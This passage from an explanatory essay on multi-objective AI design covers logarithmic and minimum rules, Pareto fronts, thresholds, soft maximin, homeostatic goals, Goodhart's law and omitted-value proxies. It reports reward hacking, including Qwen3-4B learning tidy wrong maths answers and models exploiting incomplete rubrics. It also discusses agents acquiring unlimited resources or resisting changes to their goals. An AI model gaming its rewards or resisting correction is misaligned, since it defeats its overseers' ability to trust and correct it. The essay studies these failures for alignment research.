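Only the agent with targets leaves any units unused. The logarithm and minimum rules correct imbalance, but agents that follow them still use every unit they can get, so neither rule stops unlimited pursuit.

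Diminishing returns do make an agent more careful about how it gets more, as with the bounded agents considering a takeover. If a gamble would multiply the logarithmic agent's 100 units by a billion on success but leave it with one unit on failure, the agent takes it only when the chance of success is above 18%.

How evenly an agent shares depends on how fast the returns diminish. With square roots in place of logarithms, the split is about 69 and 31. With each amount raised to the power of 0.9, which is nearly linear, it is about 98 and 2. With some curves, the agent may make none of one good. Suppose the weights are 0.995 and 0.005, and the value of each good is ln(1 + amount). The first unit of B is worth at most 0.005, while the hundredth unit of A is worth almost 0.01, so the agent makes no B. This can't happen with the plain logarithm, because its slope grows without limit as the amount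 approaches zero.

### Linear in utilities or linear in amounts

Harsanyi's theorem leads to a weighted sum of utilities, but an agent that maximises such a sum need not put everything into one goal. The agent that splits its material 60–40 also maximises a weighted sum. Its utilities are ln a and ln b, and it adds them in fixed proportions, as Harsanyi requires. It can still favour a split because the sum is linear in the utilities but not in the amounts.

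So the theorem doesn't determine whether a consistent agent neglects some of its goals. That depends on how much one more unit counts toward each goal when there is already plenty. Designers who award a point for every item have chosen, perhaps without realizing it, to make the thousandth item count as much as the first.

### The shape of the Pareto front

So far, the agent could swap one unit of A for one unit of B at any point, so its Pareto front was a straight line. In real trade-offs, the front is often curved. It bows outward if some of the material suits A and some suits B, because an agent that makes only A wastes the material best suited to B. It bows inward if each good is much more efficient to make in bulk, because an agent that divides its effort does badly at both.

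| Pareto front | Weighted sum of amounts | Weighted sum of logarithms | The smaller amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight: a + b = 100 | 100 and 0 | 60 and 40 | 50 and 50 |
| Bows outward: a² + b² = 100² | 83 and 55 | 77 and 63 | 71 and 71 |
| Bows inward: √a + √b = 10 | 100 and 0 | 36 and 16 | 25 and 25 |

On a graph with A on one axis and B on the other, all the points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line. The agent in effect moves that line outward as far as it can while still touching the front. If the front bows outward, the line last touches it somewhere along the curve, here at about 83 of A and 55 of B, but if the front bows inward, the line last touches it at an end. So even a plain weighted sum can produce a balanced result, provided that the agent has to give up more and more of one objective for each extra unit of the other as it approaches either extreme.

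Diminishing returns work the same way. Plotting ln a and ln b instead of a and b turns the straight front into a curve that bows outward, and the weighted sum picks a point partway along it.

On a front that bows inward, changing the weights can move the agent from one end to the other, but no weights will make it choose 36 and 16. In *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley point out that the best compromise may lie at such a point, and the designers would then have to settle for something worse. *Scalar reward is not enough* bases part of its case for separate rewards on the same limitation.

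A common test of this problem is Deep Sea Treasure, a game in which a submarine looks for treasure. More distant treasures are worth more, but each step loses a point, and in one version the front bows inward. Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, trained agents on that version with 11 different pairs of weights and repeated the experiment ten times. They compared the weighted sum with the *Chebyshev* rule, which takes an ideal point where every objective is at its best and minimises the largest weighted shortfall from it. If the ideal is 100 of each good, the Chebyshev rule selects 60 and 40 on the straight front. On the inward-bowing front it selects about 42 and 13, which a weighted sum cannot do.

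Shah and Jeewa found weaknesses in both rules in tests on Deep Sea Treasure and a larger game. The agents favoured certain regions of the front and often lost good solutions they had found earlier in training. Even if a rule would pick a balanced outcome from a complete list of options, a learning agent using it may not find that outcome or keep it.

An agent can also avoid an inward bow by acting at random. If it tosses a fair coin to choose between making 100 of A and 100 of B, it makes 50 of each on average, which is better than a guaranteed 25 of each. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023) prove a general version of this in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. In a task that never ends and has a finite number of situations and actions, the average results available to an agent that may randomise never form a front that bows inward. In theory, then, every point on the front can be reached with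 some choice of weights.

But Lu and colleagues also show why this is of little practical use. In their worked example, the front consists of flat edges that meet at corners, and almost every choice of weights leads to a corner. Weights can lead to a point between corners only if they match the edge's slope exactly, and then every point on that edge has the same weighted sum. Lu and colleagues break these ties by adding a small bonus to the reward, a strongly concave function of the agent's action probabilities. In simulated robot tasks, their method's results varied much less between training runs than those of other weighted-sum methods.

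An agent can be balanced on average and still go to an extreme every time. The agent that tosses a coin makes 50 of each good on average but never has both. If A is food and B is water, nobody survives either outcome. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley distinguish two calculations that an agent might maximise. It can apply the combination rule to each outcome and then take the average, which gives the coin toss a score of zero under the minimum rule. Or it can average the amounts first and then apply the rule, which gives the same coin toss a score of 50. Designers who want balance on every occasion need the first calculation. The second may be good enough if surpluses on some days can make up for shortages on others.

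A rule can favor balance without wasting achievable gains. Agarwal, Aggarwal and Lan (2021) show that if a concave rule always rises when any one objective rises, the best policy under that rule lies on the Pareto front. Scoring by the minimum doesn't quite meet this condition. If the agent can't make more than 30 of B, it gets the same score for making 30 of A as for making 70, so it has no reason to make the extra 40. A small bonus for the total would break the tie.

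### When going all the way to one side is right

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argues in *When Goodharting is optimal* that pursuing only one goal can be the right choice. He imagines a robot on a row of three squares. Only one of the two end squares earns it a point for each turn it spends there, and it can never find out which. It assigns a 50.1% probability to the left square and 49.9% to the right. To maximise its expected points, it goes left and stays there forever.

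Even someone who cares only about the right-hand square should prefer this extreme policy in advance, although it looks reckless when the odds are so close. Suppose they have to choose the robot's policy before learning which end the robot will think more likely. If the robot goes all the way to the likelier end, they have an even chance of getting every turn. If it walks back and forth, it spends half its turns crossing the middle, and they get only one turn in four.

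The comparison slightly understates how well a compromise can do, because the robot could cross just once. Suppose it starts on the left and has 100 turns. Staying there earns 50.1 points on average, while spending 50 turns on the left, one in the middle and 49 on the right earns 49.5. The extreme policy averages about half a point more, but it ends with either 100 points or nothing, whereas the divided one is certain to end with 49 or 50. Anyone who values the hundredth point even slightly less than the first would divide the time.

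Armstrong thinks people dislike the extreme policy partly because they know their real goals have diminishing returns, which the example leaves out. A world with twice as much friendship and no fun is worse than a world with both. He gives the robot a mild version of diminishing returns, in which a turn on a square where it has already spent n turns earns 1/(ln n + 1) points. The best policy then visits both ends infinitely often, as long as the robot gives each one a nonzero probability, however small.

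A robot that visits both ends "infinitely often" can still neglect one of them for a very long time. If it is 99% confident in the left end, a turn there stays more valuable than a first turn on the right until ln n reaches about 98, which takes roughly 10⁴² turns. The robot will eventually give the unlikely goal some attention, but far too late to matter to anyone. Diminishing returns protect an unlikely goal in practice only if they set in quickly compared with the time and resources available.

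The robot's choice also depends on whether one action can serve both goals. Armstrong adds a square that earns 0.7 points a turn if the left-hand reward is the true one and 0.5 if the right-hand one is. The robot expects 0.60 points a turn there, against 0.50 at the left end, so it chooses the compromise even though its rewards are linear. But if another square earns 1.5 points under the left-hand reward and loses 0.1 under the right-hand one, the robot goes there, damaging the goal it thinks slightly less likely.

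His other conditions concern how the designers set up the calculation. The agent should weight every candidate reward by its probability, because picking only the most likely one would overlook compromises such as the 0.7 and 0.5 square. The true reward also has to be among the candidates, and the agent must not lower its probability just because it is complicated. Armstrong considers this the hardest condition to meet, since people's real goals are probably more complicated than any proxy.

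### Putting goals on the same scale

The remaining condition is that the rewards share a common scale. Suppose someone starts counting B in half-units, so that 100 units of material make 200 of them. Nothing physical has changed, but under the weighted sum of amounts B can now earn 80 points and A only 60, so the agent switches from making only A to making only B. The logarithmic agent still makes the same amounts of each, because doubling every count of B adds the same constant to its score whatever it makes. The agent that maximises the smaller count moves from 50 of each to about 67 units of A and 33 of the original units of B.

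*Normalisation* means rescaling the goals before combining them, for example so that the worst achievable result on each scores 0 and the best scores 1. Without it, a goal with larger numbers can dominate. A reward that the agent thinks is only 1% likely counts as much as a certain one if its scores are a hundred times larger. The problem gets worse with many candidate rewards, because a few will probably be unusually easy to score highly on, and a maximiser will concentrate on those. Armstrong compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize.

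Armstrong admits that every standard way of normalising adds some distortion. Scaling by the best achievable result, for instance, makes the scale depend on what the agent can do. If the agent finds a way to make ten times as much B, each unit of B counts for a tenth as much. A commenter on his essay noticed a similar problem with uncertainty about diminishing returns. If the designers aren't sure how fast returns fall and average several possible curves, the curve whose returns fall slowest produces the largest numbers and dominates the average. At 100 units, a square root gives 10, while a power of 0.9 gives about 63. Armstrong's answer was to normalise the curves as well.

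### Minimum levels

Designers can avoid some of these problems by setting minimum levels. The standard way to do this is *thresholded lexicographic ordering*, which Tercan and Prabhu (2024) define in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*. Designers rank the objectives by importance and give each one except the last a threshold. Any score above the threshold counts as equal to the threshold. To compare two options, the agent looks at the most important objective first and moves on to the next only if the options tie. For the last objective, a higher score is always better.

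Suppose B comes first, with a threshold of 30. The agent makes 30 of B and spends the other 70 units on A. The designer doesn't have to decide how much A a unit of B is worth, which is an advantage when the objectives are as different as money, time and carbon emissions. But with 1,000 units the agent makes 30 of B and 970 of A, because the last objective has no upper limit and gets everything left over. With only 25 units it makes 25 of B and no A, whereas a logarithmic agent would make 15 of A and 10 of B.

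Below the threshold, B has absolute priority. The agent would rather have 30 of B and nothing else than 29.9 of B and a million of A. No gamble can make up for the difference, so the agent breaks von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity condition and has no ordinary utility function. Without a threshold, the priority applies at every level of B. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) gives algorithms that maximise the first reward and then the second only as far as the first allows, and proves that they converge on the right behaviour. In the 100-unit example, an agent that put B first in this way would make 100 of B and no A.

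A softer version sets an allowance relative to the best achievable result. In Tercan and Prabhu's example of a journey, a threshold requires the agent to arrive within 30 minutes, while an allowance lets it take up to 20% longer than the fastest possible trip. The allowance gives the agent more time when the roads are bad, but less time as it becomes more capable, whether or not anyone needs the extra speed.

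Thresholds are also hard to learn. Most reinforcement learning methods assume that the best action depends only on the agent's current situation. But an agent with 29 units of B should make one more, and an agent with 30 should switch to A, even if their surroundings look identical. As Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley explain, the agent therefore has to keep track of how much it has already earned. If designers instead give it a single combined score, they have to wait until the end of the task, because a total that passes the threshold can fall back below it. The agent then gets very little feedback to learn from.

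Tercan and Prabhu found that existing threshold methods fail on a very common kind of task, in which the top objective is to reach a destination and the others concern the route. They propose adjusting the agent's behaviour directly. At each step, their algorithm searches for a change that improves the most important objective still below its threshold without harming those ranked above it.

### Soft maximin

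*Maximin* is the rule of making the worst score as high as possible. *Soft maximin* puts most of the emphasis on the worst score but still gives some credit for the others. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, tested several functions of this kind. They called the most successful SFELLA. It transforms each score x separately and then adds the results:

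- If x is above zero, its value is ln(x + 1).
- If x is zero or below, its value is 1 − e⁻ˣ.

A score of 3 counts as about 1.4, while a score of −3 counts as about −19. To make up for a −3 on one objective, the agent would need a score of nearly 200 million on another. A large enough gain can still make up for any finite loss, so no objective ever gets the absolute priority it could have in a thresholded ordering.

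Smith and colleagues compared SFELLA with a thresholded method from *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2021). That method gives the agent a task score and a safety score for leaving its surroundings undisturbed. The agent first tries to bring the safety score up to a threshold, and only then maximises the task score.

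The tests took place in four small grid worlds. In two, an agent had to deliver bottles along a corridor. It could save time by carrying two at once, but it might then drop one, and in the "breakable" version it couldn't pick the bottle up again. In the Doors world, the quickest route went through doors that the agent was supposed to close behind it. In the Sokoban world, the agent had to move a box out of its way, and the shortest method was to push the box into a corner, where it would be permanently stuck. The researchers judged the agents by another score, hidden from the agents, that subtracted points for dropped bottles, open doors and stuck boxes. Each agent trained for 5,000 rounds, and the researchers repeated every test 100 times.

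| Average hidden score during training | Plain sum | Thresholded | SFELLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | 1.48 | 1.81 | 6.54 |
| Unbreakable bottles | 28.76 | 27.09 | 27.99 |
| Doors | −0.47 | 3.87 | 4.38 |
| Sokoban | −14.97 | 10.76 | −10.29 |

During training, when agents are still making mistakes, SFELLA scored much better than the thresholded method in the breakable bottles task and much worse in Sokoban. After training, the thresholded method and the best of the new functions differed very little, so SFELLA's advantage was mainly faster learning. The thresholded agent sometimes picked up two bottles and then stalled, because every step towards the destination risked dropping one. SFELLA always gave some credit for finishing the job, so the agent had a reason to keep moving.

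The results also depended heavily on scale, as expected from the argument about normalisation. When the researchers multiplied the safety score in Sokoban by ten, SFELLA rose from −10.29 to 10.92, slightly ahead of the thresholded method. When they multiplied the safety score for breakable bottles by a hundred, SFELLA fell to −3.49 and the plain sum scored 6.05. Vamplew and colleagues had tuned their threshold to the original scale, while nobody had tuned SFELLA, which may explain part of the gap in Sokoban. But a designer who doesn't know the right scale in advance can't rely on either method.

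In another experiment, Smith and colleagues applied SFELLA to each reward as it arrived instead of to the agent's estimate of its total future reward. The agent lost its advantage with breakable bottles and did much worse than the thresholded agent in Doors. The researchers attribute this mainly to differences in learning speed. Where the curve is applied also matters more generally, because only a curve on the total makes further reward for a goal count for less once the agent has already served that goal well. If the agent transforms ten separate rewards of 1 and adds them up, they are worth 10 × ln 2, or about 6.9, while a single total of 10 is worth ln 11, or about 2.4.

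Later tests by the same team come closer to the 100-unit example. The agent could move between a square with food and a square with drink, and collecting either one used up some of the other. The agent with a plain sum settled on one resource, while agents using SFELLA or a similar function with a ceiling alternated between the two. When the researchers added a square with gold and raised its value, the agent with the ceiling mostly ignored it, while the SFELLA agent collected far more gold, giving up only a little food and drink. Because the logarithm has no ceiling, it makes an agent more responsive to large opportunities. This is useful in a game, and it is also why the logarithmic agent with 1,000 units uses them all.

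### Homeostatic objectives

Bodies keep temperature and blood sugar near healthy levels rather than maximising them, since too much is as dangerous as too little. An agent with *homeostatic objectives* treats its goals the same way. A simple way to model this is to penalise the squared distance from each target. If the targets are 10 units each of A and B, an agent with only 12 units splits the shortfall, making 6.8 of A and 5.2 of B, because the penalty for neglecting either good grows quickly as the gap widens. With 100 units, it makes 10 of each and stops.

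Supporters think this suits many human needs better than a curve that never stops rising. A person can have too much food, company or novelty, so an agent that maximised any of them would harm the person it was meant to help. An agent that has met its targets can also stop acting, so it has less to gain from taking more resources and perhaps less reason to resist correction. That last benefit disappears if the task is to keep the amounts at 10 forever, as with the AI whose goal was to keep its car red.

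The main objection is that an agent may spend without limit on holding its targets exactly. Suppose the agent can't control the amounts perfectly. The expected squared distance from a target has two parts:

expected penalty = (average amount − target)² + variance

The variance measures how much the amount fluctuates around its average. An agent whose average is exactly on target still gains by reducing the fluctuations. If using r units for sensors and repairs reduces the variance to 1/r, the agent will use all 80 of its spare units for them, or 980 if it has 1,000 units in total. The agent will stop at 20 units only if it is certain of hitting its targets.

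A tolerance band doesn't fully solve this. Even if any amount from 9 to 11 is equally good, more control still helps as long as the amount might drift outside the band. The agent could also leave the guarding to another machine, like the lazy AI that builds an energetic successor.

Supporters reply that protecting a target always uses resources, and that a well-designed agent has many goals. Protecting one target too much would damage the others, and each further layer of protection should be worth less than the last. This argument holds when the goals compete for resources. An agent that is short of food has a good reason not to spend its time building walls. But if it has enough resources for both, a goal for food gives it no reason to stop building, and if returns diminish without reaching zero, it still gains by using whatever is left. To stop, the agent needs a goal that penalises using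 resources. If it loses 0.01 points for each unit it uses on control, the agent in the example uses 10 units, whether it has 100 or 1,000.

Homeostatic agents may also behave more moderately in ordinary times than in a crisis. With a squared penalty, the penalty for being 9 units short is 81 times the penalty for being 1 unit short, so an agent far below its target has a strong motive to act drastically. Someone who wanted to manipulate it could create the shortage on purpose.

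Finally, the agent works well only if its targets are right. If people need 30 units of B but the designers set the target at 10, the agent will make 10 and leave 80 units of material unused. The logarithmic agent would have made 40 without any information about how much people needed.

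## What happens to values the mix leaves out

Logarithms, minimums and targets all divide resources among the goals in the formula, but they do nothing for a value it omits. Suppose a robot manages a household budget of 90 units. The owners care about food, heating and medicine, and a budget's true value to them is ln a + ln b + ln c, where a, b and c are the amounts spent on each. They currently spend 20 on each and leave 30 unspent, and standing orders keep every amount at 1 or above. The designers find medicine hard to score, so they tell the robot to maximise ln a + ln b.

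| | Food | Heating | Medicine | Robot's score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20 | 20 | 20 | 5.99 | 8.99 |
| After spending the idle 30 | 35 | 35 | 20 | 7.11 | 10.11 |
| When the robot has finished | 44.5 | 44.5 | 1 | 7.59 | 7.59 |
| Best for the owners | 30 | 30 | 30 | 6.80 | 10.20 |

The robot balances food and heating perfectly and cuts medicine to the minimum. If it spends the unspent money first, the owners gain at first. After that, taking 19 units from medicine adds only 0.48 to the robot's score and lowers the true value to the owners by 2.5. The owners may be slow to object, because true value stays above its starting level until medicine falls to about 4.4.

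### The general model

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, show how general this problem is. Their model has four parts:

1. L attributes describe the world, and people's utility rises with each of them.
2. A shared constraint limits what is possible. Raising any attribute always uses up some of the available resources, and each attribute has a floor below which it can't fall.
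3. The designer gives the robot a proxy that rises with J of the attributes and ignores the rest, where J is smaller than L.
4. The robot changes the world gradually and eventually pushes the proxy as high as it can go.

If the world settles into a final state, every attribute left out of the proxy is at its lowest possible value. Suppose one were still above that value. The robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. That would increase the proxy, so the state would not be final.

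That outcome may be tolerable if the floors are comfortable, but a further theorem gives a condition under which it can become arbitrarily bad. The condition, called *compactness*, is roughly that, for any chosen level of utility and ignoring the floors, changing the world far enough in any direction either violates the constraint or makes the world worse than that level. If this is true for every level, then for any incomplete proxy and any level of utility, however low, there is some floor for an omitted attribute that would let the robot reduce utility to that level. If it isn't true, the guarantee fails. In the household, lowering the floor for medicine from 1 to 0.01 reduces the final true value from 7.59 to about 3.0, and a floor of 0.0001 reduces it to −1.6.

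Given some technical assumptions, the condition holds if every attribute has diminishing returns, meaning that it adds less and less utility per unit of resources as it grows, with the gain shrinking towards zero. So the diminishing returns that lead a maximiser to balance the goals it has also make its neglect of other values more harmful. The last resources taken from medicine do the most harm, while the extra food they produce does very little good.

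Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and users have limited attention. The true utility is the sum of the four. Optimising a proxy built from any two of the four eventually leaves the designers worse off than when they started.

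A commenter on the essay *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* objects that the model excludes free improvements, such as moving from the floor to an empty bed beside you. The objection has some force, since a capable robot might find many such improvements. But the household's 30 idle units are much like a free improvement, and the robot still cuts medicine after spending them. If it found a way to double the budget to 180, it would spend 89.5 each on food and heating, and the owners would be almost exactly as well off as at the start.

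The stronger assumption is that every attribute competes for resources. A robot has no reason to remove something that uses no resources, and it may protect an omitted attribute that its measured goals depend on. If the owners had to be healthy to cook, the robot would buy some medicine.

### What each extra objective achieves

Suppose people value ten attributes in the same logarithmic way, and the budget is 300. Each attribute starts at 20, so true value starts at about 30.0. The table gives the final true value when the proxy covers some of the ten.

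| Attributes in the proxy | Floor of 1 | Floor of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.0 | −26.8 |
| 5 | 20.4 | −2.6 |
| 8 | 28.9 | 19.8 |
| 9 | 31.5 | 27.0 |
| 10 | 34.0 | 34.0 |

Each attribute added to the proxy helps, but whether that is enough depends on how badly people would fare with the missing attribute at its lowest. With a floor of 1, a proxy that covers nine of the ten attributes leaves people better off than they were, but with a floor of 0.01, omitting one is enough to leave them worse off.

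Even a complete list may fail if the proxy trades its items off wrongly, as with the robot that cleaned the attic, bedroom and kitchen. Suppose the household robot maximises 1.01a + b + c. It counts all three items accurately, but it spends 88 on food and 1 on each of the others. True value falls to 4.48, much lower than when medicine was missing from the score. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) prove that, when the possible outcomes are bounded, for any point on the Pareto front there is some proxy that rises with every attribute and leads to that point. The worst such proxy is therefore as bad as the worst point on the front. In their example, a restaurant agent values both meals served and customer satisfaction but sacrifices satisfaction completely. They prove only that such proxies exist, and do not address how likely training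 is to produce one.

Designers could keep adding objectives and correcting the weights. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) find that, under their conditions, an objective that stays safe for a sufficiently capable agent has to contain an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Their model covers any fixed objective that scores outcomes, including one that combines hand-written rules, human ratings and a list of principles. An extra objective supplies some of the necessary information, but a short list of objectives probably supplies very little.

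In their model, the danger comes from competence. A humanoid robot with an untrained network falls over, while a superintelligent robot that maximises a random score might rearrange the world to raise that score. They conclude that limiting an agent's capabilities by the right amount can prevent catastrophe and still produce valuable results.

Language models already show a milder form of the problem when developers train them on rubrics, lists of criteria that another model checks. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) warns that models may exploit whatever an incomplete rubric leaves unmeasured. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines 12,956 criteria for 500 prompts. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria about what to avoid carried 8.6%. Designers can list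 the facts an answer should include much more easily than all the ways it could be bloated, misleading or overconfident. After training, answers met 42.5% of the first kind of criteria, up from 27.6%, but 49.6% of the second kind, down from 51.6%. The drop is small, though, and the second kind did count towards the score, so this is closer to giving a value too little weight than to leaving it out.

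*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests omission more directly, using physicians' criteria that were not part of the training reward. With a weighted sum, the trained models covered more of the required points, but their answers were less appropriate than the untrained model's. Meeting easy criteria had made up for missing a critical one. When the researchers grouped the criteria into dimensions that an answer had to satisfy together, appropriateness rose and coverage did not fall. So a better combination rule can sometimes protect qualities outside the score, presumably because they overlap with critical criteria inside it. In the household, medicine has no such connection to food or heating, so no way of combining those two would protect it.

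### Holding things fixed or changing the proxy

One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose is to limit the robot's impact by making it leave every omitted attribute unchanged. If medicine has to stay at 20, the robot stops at 35, 35 and 20, and every gain in its score is a real gain for the owners. In practice, methods for limiting impact can only approximate this.

The other remedy is to let people update the proxy. At regular intervals, they look at the world and then switch the robot off, leave its proxy alone or give it a new one. This alone guarantees nothing, because between inspections the robot might destroy a huge amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot is efficient, so it never sacrifices more than its gains require. People can then build the proxy from the attributes with the highest *sensitivity*,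 which is the extra utility from spending one more unit of resources on them. Small changes that raise this proxy also raise true utility if the chosen attributes are strictly more sensitive than the rest. People have to replace the proxy before the changes become large, so the robot must work slowly enough for them to keep up and must not stop them from changing its goal.

Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible outcome in the model, even though no single proxy is complete. Suppose the household spends 10 on food, 20 on heating and 60 on medicine. The owners have the robot balance food and medicine, the most and least sensitive items, while keeping heating fixed. It moves both to 35, and true value rises from 9.39 to 10.11. Heating is now the most sensitive item, so the owners pair it with food, and the robot moves both to 27.5. More rounds bring all three towards 30.

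The owners can do this only if they know how much another unit of medicine would be worth, which the designers could not measure. Neth makes this objection in *Against Proxy Optimization* and adds that people who could measure everything would have little need for a proxy. The remedy works best when people can check the missing values occasionally but would find it impractical to track them all the time.

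### Neth's conditions for proxy failure

Neth, a philosopher, also argues that compactness is the wrong condition, because it can hold even when optimisation does no harm. If the floor for medicine were 10, the household would still satisfy compactness, but the robot would finish at 40, 40 and 10, with a true value of 9.68. The owners would be better off than at the start because the floor would stop the robot from cutting medicine any further.

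Compactness fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get, even when optimisation is harmful. Neth takes an example with two attributes and squeezes its utility function into the range from 0 to 1 without changing how it ranks outcomes. The robot behaves as before and still misses the best outcome, but compactness no longer holds.

Neth suggests two replacements:

- **Minimal Balance.** In every outcome that is best for people, at least one omitted attribute is above its floor. A robot that drives them all to their floors therefore never reaches the best outcome.
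- **Actual Balance.** Some omitted attribute is above its floor now, and every possible outcome with that attribute at its floor is worse than the present. The robot will then eventually make things worse than if it had done nothing.

The household meets both conditions if the floor for medicine is 1, but only Minimal Balance if the floor is 10. Actual Balance is more useful to a designer, who can ask whether any amount of food and heating would make up for having the least possible medicine. Answering this requires only a ranking of outcomes, not a numerical measure of how good each one is.

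Neth's results concern the long run and don't establish how soon a proxy will fail. Neth suggests optimising the best available proxy until things start to get worse, then looking for a better one. This requires people to notice the decline, but harm from an omitted value may show up late or have several possible causes. Doing well on several proxies at once helps in some cases, but they may all leave out the same value.

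### Errors in what the mix does measure

So far the robot has read every amount in its score correctly. Now suppose the score includes medicine, but the robot misreads some of the bills. This is measurement error, and it calls for different solutions than leaving medicine out of the score. Averaging several estimates of the medicine bill may cancel some of the error, but the robot can't learn anything about medicine from food bills, no matter how many it reads correctly.

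A simple model of the regressional form of Goodhart's law is M = G + ξ, where M is the measured score, G is the true goal and ξ is the error. If the goal and the error are both normally distributed around zero and the error's variance is a quarter of the goal's, an option that scores 5 has an expected true value of 4. The score is an overestimate, but options with higher scores are still better on average.

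The extremal form is more serious, and Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two versions of it. A designer may have fitted too simple a formula, such as a straight line that matches ordinary cases but misses a curve further out. Or the relationship itself may change, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for, an error that more data from ordinary weather would not correct.

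### How large the errors can get

Even in the simple model, the result depends on how common very large errors are. In a normal distribution, which has *light tails*, a value at least four standard deviations above average has less than a 1% chance of being at least five above. A distribution has *heavy tails* if the chance of exceeding a value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as the value increases. Under a power law whose density falls as x⁻³·⁵, a value above 4 has a 57% chance of being above 5.

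When an option's true value and the error in its score both have light tails, a very high score usually comes from a good option with a fairly lucky error. When both have heavy tails, a very high score usually comes almost entirely from one or the other. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, work out what happens as someone selects for ever higher scores.

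| True goal | Error | Effect of ever stricter selection |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Harmless: the goal keeps improving |
| Between 0 and 1 | Exponential | Useless after a point: the goal levels off |
| Between 0 and 1 | Power law | Harmful after a point: the goal falls back to its original average |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | Helpful: the score becomes an excellent guide |
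| Power law | Power law with a much thicker tail | Harmful: the top scores become negatively correlated with the goal |
| No lower limit | Thickest tail where the goal is worst | The goal can fall without limit |

A high correlation between score and goal offers less protection than it seems to. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that with heavy-tailed errors and a correlation of 0.9, selecting more narrowly than about the top half of options may do harm. Safely picking the top 1% could require a correlation of 0.99995. These figures don't apply to every case. In one of their examples, where the goal also followed a power law, harm began only at about the top one in four million.

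*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* points out that if the error is independent of the goal, choosing by score is never worse on average than choosing at random, because a better option always has at least as good a chance of passing the threshold. Independent error can make selection useless, but it can't explain why the household ends up worse off than it began. In the household's case, the gap between the robot's score and the true value is −ln c, which is largest when medicine is lowest. Leaving out a value is therefore an especially dangerous kind of error, because the robot can increase the error by damaging what people value.

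In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the assumption that the goal and the error are independent. If both are normally distributed and the goal varies more, optimisation still improves the goal. But they construct another case, in which large errors tend to accompany poor outcomes and optimisation drives the goal to its minimum. Surprisingly, the goal falls faster in that case when the error has a lighter tail, so the thickness of the tail isn't all that matters.

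In a simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, such errors arise even though the formula leaves nothing out. A program recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever it shows. The score used to choose among 100,000 versions of the program has the right formula but greatly underestimates the drift. The score correlates at 0.8 with the user's true satisfaction. Yet the version with the highest score gives a satisfaction of 986, while the best version gives 56,539.

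Adding an objective can fill a gap, but it also adds a new source of error. If designers sum the scores for nine well-measured goals and a tenth whose error has a much heavier tail, the highest totals will mostly come from errors in the tenth score. Taking the minimum of the scores instead limits this problem, since one inflated score can't raise the minimum above the other scores.

Developers often try to limit such errors by penalising a language model for departing from its original behaviour, as measured by *KL divergence*. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) shows that this can fail when errors have heavy tails. For example, if a model gains a one-in-a-million chance of producing an answer that the score overrates by a billion points, its average score rises by 1,000, though its behaviour barely changes. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*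 (2026) finds that generating several answers and keeping the one with the highest score avoids the severe form of this failure, at least when extreme scores are rarer than under a power law.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that developers can't find out in advance which kind of error they face, because they would need to know the true goal. They treat harmful over-optimisation as a plausible default and call for a limit on how hard developers optimise general-purpose AI. Not knowing whether the errors are heavy-tailed doesn't show that they are, so this argument supports caution more than it supports expecting disaster. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* recommends making the evaluator's errors light-tailed, and notes that this may be easier for some kinds of work, such as mathematical proofs that a computer can check.

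## What language models do with several rewards

Training a language model on several rewards can make it worse at one of them, even when every reward is accurate and a single response could earn them all. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, found this with Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. They trained it on 10,000 maths problems and scored each response in three ways:

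- **Accuracy.** One point if the final answer is correct, otherwise nothing.
- **Format.** One point if the response consists of a block of reasoning followed by a block containing the answer, otherwise nothing.
- **Length.** One point for up to 2,800 tokens (words or pieces of words), falling steadily to nothing at 3,000.

The total reward was the sum of the accuracy, format and length rewards, weighted equally, so a perfect response earned 3. Between steps 35 and 40 of training, the average total rose from 1.445 to 1.973, even though accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The combined reward for format and length rose from about 1.19 to 1.88 out of a possible 2. The responses also became much shorter, as the model was learning to write brief, well-formatted answers that were wrong.

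This is imbalance, but its cause differs from that of the agent that turned all 100 units of material into good A. For that agent, the lopsided outcome really did have the highest weighted sum. Here a short, tidy, correct answer earns 3 and a short, tidy, wrong one earns 2, so a maximiser of the total would solve every problem it could. The formula had its peak in the right place, and training led the model somewhere else. (On the hardest problems there is some real conflict, because a model that needs a lot of reasoning may reach the token limit before it finishes its answer, and so lose the format and length points together.)

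### How easy rewards crowd out hard ones

Adding rewards together hides which objectives a response met. If correctness, formatting and length each earn 1 point, a correct answer that is badly formatted and too long gets the same total as a wrong, badly formatted answer of the right length. The learning algorithm receives only the total, so it treats the two responses identically.

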